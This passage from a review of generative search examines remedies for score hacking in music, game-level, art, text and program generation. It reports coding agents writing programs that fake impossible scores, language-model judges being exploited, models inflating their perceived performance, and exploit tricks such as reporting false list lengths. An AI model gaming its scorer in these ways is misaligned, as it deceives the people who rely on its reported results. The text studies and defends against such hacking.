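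The second case is a success. In 1999, a group of musicians and developers worked with Peter Bentley to evolve dance music, scoring each track by its resemblance to a set of number-one hits. Lehman and colleagues describe the eight-bar samples as surprisingly good, with complex drum rhythms and a clear resemblance to the targets. Some of the finished music did well in clubs, where the dancers did not know how it had been made. But a musician chose which samples to use and combined them into whole pieces, which professionals then produced. The score only had to guide the search to some usable samples, which is much easier than picking a finished piece.

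## Tests of remedies

In the dance-music project, a musician picked the usable samples after the search finished. Other designers have tried to improve the search itself by changing the score, retraining the critic, restricting the candidates, keeping a varied population or bringing in a different judge. The best test of a remedy would run the same search with and without it and have people rate both sets of outputs. Few studies do this, and some remedies are supported only by advice.

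### Changing the score

A designer can stop rewarding a feature once a candidate has enough of it. Machado, Romero and Manaris (2014), in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, describe an earlier program that looked for greyscale images that are visually complex but easy to take in. It estimated visual complexity, *V*, from JPEG compression. It estimated how hard the image is to take in, *P*, from fractal compression, which describes an image through parts that resemble each other. Leaving out a third term, the score was

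$$\frac{\min(\alpha, V)^a}{\max(\beta, P)^b}$$

Once *V* reaches α, more complexity doesn't raise the score, so the search stops favoring busier images. Machado and colleagues report a wide range of images "with arguable aesthetic merit", but they don't compare them with images evolved without the caps. Caps also create ties, because these two terms give the same value to all images past both limits.

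Scoring melodies by how close a feature is to its usual value in the corpus penalises too much of the feature as well as too little. Herremans and colleagues had mixed results when they used the corpus's usual likelihood as the target. Many odd melodies can also match a single target value. Matching a whole distribution is stricter, but the designer must then choose the direction of the KL divergence.

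Lucas and Volz tested both directions on levels for *Super Mario Bros.*, in which the player runs and jumps through a landscape of tiles. They slid a window of 4 × 4 tiles over the first level of the game and counted each pattern. With *P* for the pattern frequencies in the real level and *Q* for those in a candidate, the score was

$$F = -\left[\,w\,D(P\|Q) + (1-w)\,D(Q\|P)\,\right]$$

Suppose that 70 per cent of the windows in a real level show sky, 20 per cent ground and 10 per cent pipes. A dull candidate has 80 per cent sky, 20 per cent ground and no pipes. A glitchy one has 60 per cent sky, 20 per cent ground, 10 per cent pipes and 10 per cent broken pipes, which never occur in the real level. If we count a missing pattern as 0.1 per cent to avoid dividing by zero, the divergences in bits are:

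| Candidate | $D(P\|Q)$ | $D(Q\|P)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Glitchy | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Setting *w* = 1 penalizes missing patterns heavily, and the glitchy level scores better than the dull one. Setting *w* = 0 penalizes novel patterns heavily and reverses the ranking. At *w* = 0.5, both levels score 0.34.

Lucas and Volz saw the same effects in their evolved levels. With *w* = 0, every pattern came from the real level, but the search left out many interesting ones and filled the space with sky. With *w* = 1, the levels included many of the interesting patterns, but also many that the real level lacks. They settled on 0.5, and thought that 0.6 or 0.7 might look better, though with an occasional anomaly. Both divergences are zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the direction would not matter if the search could match the corpus perfectly. It matters here because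 a short level has no room for every pattern and the search stops before it finds the best arrangement.

The researchers reached these verdicts by looking at the levels. They left playtests for future work, so a level that looks good might be impossible to finish. The scores can also be misleading. Evolved levels 30 tiles wide scored better than any stretch of the real level of the same width, because the search packed in patterns that the real level spreads over several phases. The score does not measure that progression, much as a table of note pairs does not record where a melody's climax falls.

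Combining several measures makes it harder to score well by exploiting one of them. Jon and Bojar got their best translations from the sum of three scores, though most of the gain came from picking the best of the 40 starting candidates. With a sum, a high score on one measure can still make up for a low score on another. For example, a candidate with scores of 1.0 and 0.2 beats one with 0.55 on both, by 1.2 to 1.1. If the designer uses the lower of the two scores instead, the balanced candidate wins by 0.55 to 0.2. Neither rule helps against a fault that both measures miss.

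A search that maximises likelihood can evade a penalty for copying. If the rule forbids sharing more than seven notes in a row with any corpus piece, the search can join up copied passages of seven notes each. Lowering the limit shortens these passages, but a limit that is too low also forbids the common short phrases that define the style.

### Retraining the critic

Another remedy is to retrain the critic with the outputs it misjudged. Machado and colleagues built this into a system for evolving art. They wanted to avoid training on ratings, partly because an earlier attempt by Baluja and colleagues had worked poorly. The network in that attempt had an error of 0.20 on new images, hardly better than the 0.24 from random guesses with the same spread as the ratings.

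The researchers trained a network to distinguish famous paintings from images made by an evolutionary program. The paintings were 3,322 works by 14 artists, including Monet and Picasso. The other class began with 3,500 random images from the program. The network received only 41 measurements of each image, such as its complexity and average colour. In each round, the program evolved a population of 50 images for 50 generations towards the painting class. The researchers then added all the evolved images to the other class and retrained the network.

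The search ran for 11 rounds, and in every one it found images that the critic network classed as paintings. The network scored images from 0 to 10, and anything above 4.9 counted as a painting. The best image passed that threshold in generation 4 of the first round and generation 16 of the last. Every round started from the same random images, so the delay came from the new critic. But the task did not get steadily harder, since an image in the tenth round had reached 9.84 by generation 10. The last round still produced images that scored 10.

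The style of the images changed from round to round, which was the main aim. *Breaking the Mould* (2020) describes a later system of this kind that also seeks novelty through changes of style. To remedy hacking, though, the method has to bring the images closer to good paintings, and Machado and colleagues explain why this does not happen steadily. If the critic used only two measurements, with paintings clustered around (4, 3) and the program's images around (6, 4), a rule that accepts any image with a first measurement of at most 5.5 would separate them perfectly. It would also accept an image at (0, 10), which resembles neither group. The next round of training can exclude that region, but the search may then find another.

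They argue that the images must eventually converge on the paintings, if erratically, provided that the search and the critic always perform well enough. That is a demanding condition, because there are far more unexplored regions with 41 measurements than with two, and each round adds only 2,500 images.

To see what retraining had done to the critic, they tested the first and eleventh networks on pictures that neither had seen.

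| Pictures | Classed as paintings, round 1 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 masterpieces by other artists | 99.68% | 96.88% |
| 947 paintings from a Google image search | 96.41% | 90.92% |
| 278 images that people evolved by hand | 17.99% | 10.07% |

The eleventh critic rejected more images of every kind. It made 22 fewer mistakes on the evolved images and about 108 more on the two sets of paintings. Machado and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic got better at recognising the program's images without losing much of its ability to recognise paintings, but a stricter threshold alone could produce the same pattern.

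Students had picked the evolved images in this test as their favourites for an online gallery. Rejecting nine-tenths of them is correct if the critic's task is to identify paintings, but a critic of quality should have accepted many of them. Putting every evolved image in the bad class trains the critic to detect where an image came from. Nguyen and colleagues' retrained classifier had the same problem with recognisable Picbreeder images. A designer who wants a critic of quality would have to sort the evolved images first and add only the bad ones, which requires the human labour that the critic was supposed to save.

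### Staying close to a model of the corpus

The search can also pay a price for leaving familiar ground. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, first trained a network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. Its own melodies wandered and repeated notes excessively. They then tuned it by reinforcement learning, with points for obeying rules based on a composition textbook, such as staying in key, resolving leaps and repeating motifs. The penalty was the KL divergence from the original network:

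$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)]}{c} - D(q\|p)$$

Here *p* is the original network's distribution over melodies, *q* is the tuned network's, *r* is the number of points a melody earns, and a smaller *c* gives the rules more weight. The distribution that maximises this expression is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/c}$$

The rules reweight the original model instead of replacing it. With *c* = 0.5, the value that Jaques and colleagues thought sounded best, a reward of 3 points makes a melody about 400 times as likely relative to the others. Their 100-point penalty for an excessively repeated note effectively bans it. If every melody earned the same reward, the best *q* would be the original model *p*, and the network would keep producing ordinary samples, whereas maximising likelihood under *p* would produce a loop.

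Jaques and colleagues compared three training methods, called Q, Ψ and G. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63.3 per cent before tuning to almost zero with all three. With Q, the share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 5.9 to 75.7 per cent, and the share of melodies starting on the home note rose from 0.9 to 28.8 per cent. But with G, the share of notes out of key rose from 0.1 to 28.7 per cent.

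Listeners then compared pairs of melodies, giving 192 ratings in all. They clearly preferred each tuned version to the original network, and preferred Q and Ψ to G. This is one of the better listening tests of a rule-based score, and it shows that optimising simple rules can improve music. It does not show how much the penalty contributed, because it left out a network that Jaques and colleagues had trained on the rules alone. That network had drifted so far that the original network gave its notes about the same probability as random ones. The original network was also easy to beat, since nearly two-thirds of its notes belonged to tedious repetitions.

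The same paper reports a clear case of hacking despite the penalty. Jaques and colleagues used the method to write chemical formulas, with rewards for validity, ease of synthesis and other properties of useful drugs. The network learned to score well by writing the single letter "N" over and over, or a long chain of carbon atoms. The researchers then added penalties for formulas that were shorter than any in the training data or had longer runs of carbon. This worked against the extreme cases, but the final network still favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules. The average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, while another rewarded property, how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water, doubled. A limit taken from the corpus excludes outputs beyond the corpus's extremes, but the search can still produce many outputs close to the limit.

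Early stopping limits the search without changing how candidates are scored. It helps only if quality rises before it falls, as it did for the translations scored by BLEU but not for the Sudoku generator. Gao and colleagues' formulas give the distance at which quality peaks, but fitting them requires scores from a second judge.

The designer must save snapshots of the run and have listeners rate them. Picking the best-rated snapshot is itself a small search, and it favors snapshots whose ratings are too high by chance. If 20 snapshots are equally good and each average rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best-rated one will look about 0.9 points better than it is. New listeners who rate only the chosen snapshot will give a fairer estimate.

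A restricted representation or mutation rule makes some candidates unreachable or unlikely. Lucas and Volz found that, with 4 × 4 windows, changing random tiles produced a level no better than a random one after 10,000 evaluations. When each mutation instead copied a 4 × 4 patch from the real level into the candidate, the same number of evaluations produced what they call a "fine looking" level. Both runs used the same scoring function, so the improvement came entirely from the mutations. However, this method builds levels from copied pieces, which is harmless for small patches of ground and sky but would be less so for eight-bar phrases in music.

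### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search rewards candidates for differing from earlier ones, regardless of quality. It therefore has no quality score to hack, but nothing steers it toward good candidates either. Even with only three pitches, there are about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ possible melodies of 32 notes, so a search could keep finding new ones indefinitely without finding a good one.

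Quality-diversity search aims for outputs that are both high-scoring and varied. MAP-Elites, a common version, divides the possible outputs into a grid of cells according to features the designer chooses, such as genre and mood. At each step, the program picks a stored candidate at random, changes it, scores the result and finds its cell. It stores the new candidate there if the cell is empty or if the new candidate scores higher than the current one. Horror stories and romances are in different cells and so never replace each other, which prevents one style from taking over the whole population.

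*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used language models for every part of this loop. In its system, QDAIF, one model writes new texts from stored examples and another judges their quality and kind. The quality score comes from the probability that the second model answers "yes" when asked whether a text is, for instance, a good story about a spy and a politician.

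Each method ran for 2,000 iterations. Six people, a mix of co-authors and colleagues, then rated selected texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. The last column below combines quality with the number of different kinds of text the raters found in a set.

| Method | Quality | Quality and diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples, no search | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Search for quality only | 3.53 | 0.650 |
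| QDAIF | 3.90 | 0.772 |

A search that kept variety did better than a search for quality alone, even on quality. This is the relevant comparison for fitness hacking, and it favours keeping variety as a remedy. But writing texts from a fixed set of examples, with no search, gave better texts than the search that kept variety, and practically the same combined score. Each result is based on only 15 texts, so the differences could easily be chance.

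Bradley and colleagues also tried the method on poems, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. It covered the grid much better than asking for 200 poems did. But asking GPT-4 directly for poems of randomly chosen genres and tones worked about as well as their best version of the search.

The judge agreed with a human rater about the kind of text 73 per cent of the time, as often as two human raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same label, the judge matched it 82 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent if the label was not "neutral". The judge's quality scores also correlated with people's ratings over most of the range, but not among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking in that range, and think people may have preferred texts with slightly lower scores. Treating all scores above 0.995 as equal would be a sensible response, though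 they did not test it. Their judge dates from 2023, so a current model would probably agree with people more often, but a stronger writing model might also be better at exploiting the judge's flaws.

The starting texts made a large difference. People rated the results 3.9 on average when the search began with hand-written examples and 2.2 when it began with the model's own unguided texts. Bradley and colleagues again suspect hacking, because the second search could reach odd texts that the judge rated highly but people didn't.

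They also replaced the language-model judge with an embedding score, which measured how similar each text was to a short description of the task. The results were worse in all four versions of the search they compared. In the basic version with hand-written examples, the average human rating was 1.7, against 3.2 with the language-model judge. The highest-scoring texts had become near-repetitions of the description, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". Sorting texts into different cells did not help, because near-repetitions scored well in many of them.

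MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell, which protects against one candidate taking over but not against a bad score. In Poudel and colleagues' long run, an exploit displaced the genuine policy even though the program kept the best candidate of each kind. The designer also has to choose the features that define the cells. When Bradley and colleagues sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories neglected the other character.

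### Changing the judge

If people choose the parents, the score and the intended quality can be the same. The largest musical test is DarwinTunes, an online experiment in which the public rated short loops of sound. *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues, 2012) reports that 6,931 listeners guided the population through 2,513 generations with 85,533 ratings, or about 34 per generation. At ten seconds per rating, that is nearly 240 hours of listening.

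Afterwards, listeners rated loops from different generations side by side. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that the loops' average appeal rose rapidly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. New Atlas reports that chord clarity and rhythmic complexity rose for 500 to 600 generations. By generation 100, both were already much higher than in control populations that evolved without human selection. This comparison rules out the encoding and mutations as the sole cause of the improvement, which most music studies cannot do.

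Appeal did not fall after the peak, so this was not the rise and fall that hacking produces. MacCallum and colleagues investigated the plateau with the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average, $\bar z$, into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}$$

The first part measures selection, or whether loops with more of the trait *z* have more offspring, *w*. The second measures transmission, or how far offspring differ from their parents. Suppose the average loop has a chord clarity of 5 and listeners choose parents that average 6. The population improves by 0.8 if the offspring average 5.8, but doesn't improve if they average 5, even though the listeners chose equally well in both cases.

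MacCallum and colleagues found that the plateau came mostly from such losses in transmission. As the loops became more intricate, randomly combining parts of two parents presumably broke more of what listeners had liked. Better crossover might therefore have helped more than better judges. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* presents the experiment as evidence that listeners chose on aesthetic grounds, but reports a critic's view that real music depends more on guided changes than on random mutation. The experiment provides little evidence about whole pieces, since listeners rated only loops.

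A judge can compare two candidates instead of scoring each one. This avoids differences in how people use a scale, such as the very different rates at which GenJam mentors tapped. Dharna and colleagues note in general terms that language models can manipulate labelling systems to raise their perceived performance, which is a reason to distrust a model's absolute scores. Comparisons do not remove a judge's biases, however. If a judge prefers longer answers, the longer answer wins every comparison. The critics in Gao and colleagues' work were trained on comparisons, and searches still exploited them.

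Comparisons are well suited to a held-out check. The designer can play listeners the winner of the search and an ordinary melody sampled from the corpus model, in random order and without labels, and ask which is better. If neither is better, the sampled melody will win at least 15 of 20 independent comparisons only about 2 per cent of the time, so such a result would be good evidence that the search had made the melodies worse. The check stops being independent once the designer adjusts the score to pass it, so a long project needs new listeners from time to time.

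When candidates are programs, the judge can also read their code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested this with Vesper, a system in which coding agents write new programs and a separate agent inspects each one for exploits. Programs that fail the inspection cannot become parents. The task was to pack 26 circles into a 1-by-1 square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best known sums were about 2.636.

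The stronger of two models produced programs with scores above $10^{10}$ when there was no inspection. When an inspecting agent was added, it flagged 16.6 per cent of the stronger model's programs if the coding agents could consult a database of earlier attempts and 7.8 per cent if they could not, but none of the weaker model's programs. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more, which fits the reports from AlphaEvolve, but they tested only two models on one task, with two runs per condition.

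They also say that inspection improved the stronger model's results, and their best scores do not bear this out. Without the database, the best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without inspection. With the database, it was 2.63110 with inspection and 2.63599 without. For the weaker model, inspection went with lower scores in both cases, perhaps because it used up part of a fixed budget and had nothing to find. The uninspected runs got their valid scores from a much cheaper rule, which discarded anything above 3 afterwards. Simple geometry justifies a rule like this. The circles cannot cover more than the square's area, so

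$$\sum r_i \leq \sqrt{26 \sum r_i^2} \leq \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88$$

Such a rule would miss an exploit that reported 2.7, so an inspector could be worth using for cases like that. Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how many exploits their inspector missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected.

### Advice without test results

*Reward hacking prevention*, Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends lowering the weight of any part of the score that the search pursues at the expense of the rest, and raising the penalty for broken constraints. It also tells users to check winning programs on held-out data, hide the scoring code from the model, confirm that protected code is unchanged, block certain Python functions, run each program twice, and be suspicious of any program that finishes in microseconds.

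The page gives no test results, but some of this advice can be compared with known exploits. Checking protected code would have caught the exploit in Poudel and colleagues' long run. Blocking file operations would stop some programs from deleting their targets. A program that reports a false list length would probably pass the checks, because it can define a new kind of list without the blocked functions, gives the same answer when run twice and takes an ordinary amount of time.

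Romero, Machado and colleagues, in *On the Development of Critics in Evolutionary Computation Artists*, advise testing an art critic in stages before using it in a search. The first stage asks it to identify the artists of unfamiliar works, a task with right answers, and later stages become more subjective. This would expose a critic that cannot tell styles apart, but it would not show how the critic scores the strange candidates that a search finds. Pang and colleagues' Sudoku critic did very well on ordinary grids but failed on such candidates.

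### Testing the remedies on the trill

The trill C D C D C D, which gets the highest likelihood in the three-note example, is a convenient test case because most of the outcomes for a 32-note melody can be worked out by hand.

| Remedy | Does it reject the trill? | What could still win or pass |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for the usual likelihood | Yes | The loop C C D C C D |
| Match note pairs by KL divergence | Yes | A shuffle with the right pairs |
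| Penalise copying | Usually not | The trill |
| Ban the trills found so far | Yes | E D C D C D |
| Penalise leaving the corpus model | It becomes rare | The trill, if the rules favour it |
| Keep one winner for each share of Es | In most cells | Half a trill, then the loop C E D |
| Inspect the code | No | The trill |
| Blind comparison with sampled melodies | Very probably | A near-copy of a good tune |

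Sampled melodies of this length average 1.29 bits of surprise per step, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The trill averages 0.63 bits, about four standard deviations below that mean, so it is too predictable. The loop C C D averages 1.19 bits, well within the normal range, but it is hardly more interesting than the trill.

Comparing note pairs is a stricter test. The trill contains only the steps from C to D and from D to C, but 47 per cent of the steps in the corpus model are different ones. If we again count missing patterns as 0.1 per cent, the divergence is 2.4 bits when missing pairs are penalised heavily and 0.9 bits when novel pairs are penalised heavily. The loop C C D also fails, because it never uses E. A shuffle that keeps the right number of each pair passes easily.

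A ban on the exact trill achieves very little. Changing the first note to E lowers the average log-probability only from −0.63 to −0.64 bits per step, so the search can move to that melody, the next best. A retrained critic might generalise from the trill to its close relatives, but the art experiment suggests that the search would then find something else. MAP-Elites has a similar difficulty if its cells are defined by the number of different notes, because the same altered trill scores best in the three-note cell. Defining the cells by the share of Es works better. In the cell where Es make up 18 per cent of the notes, as in the corpus model, the best-scoring long melody consists of the trill for a little under half its length and repeats C E D for the rest.

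Under Jaques and colleagues' penalty, the generator samples melodies instead of looking for the most likely one, so the trill should be rare. The original model produces it only about once in 750,000 melodies that start on C. Points from the rules can still make it common. With *c* = 0.5, the trill would make up half the output if it earned 6.8 points more than every other melody. A rule against repeated notes would not penalise the trill, because it never plays the same note twice in a row. Their rule that a melody should have a single highest note would penalise it, because the trill reaches its highest note, D, 16 times.

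Listeners would probably reject the trill, the loops and most of the shuffles within seconds. They might not reject the near-copy, so the designer also needs to measure the winner's distance from the nearest work in the corpus.
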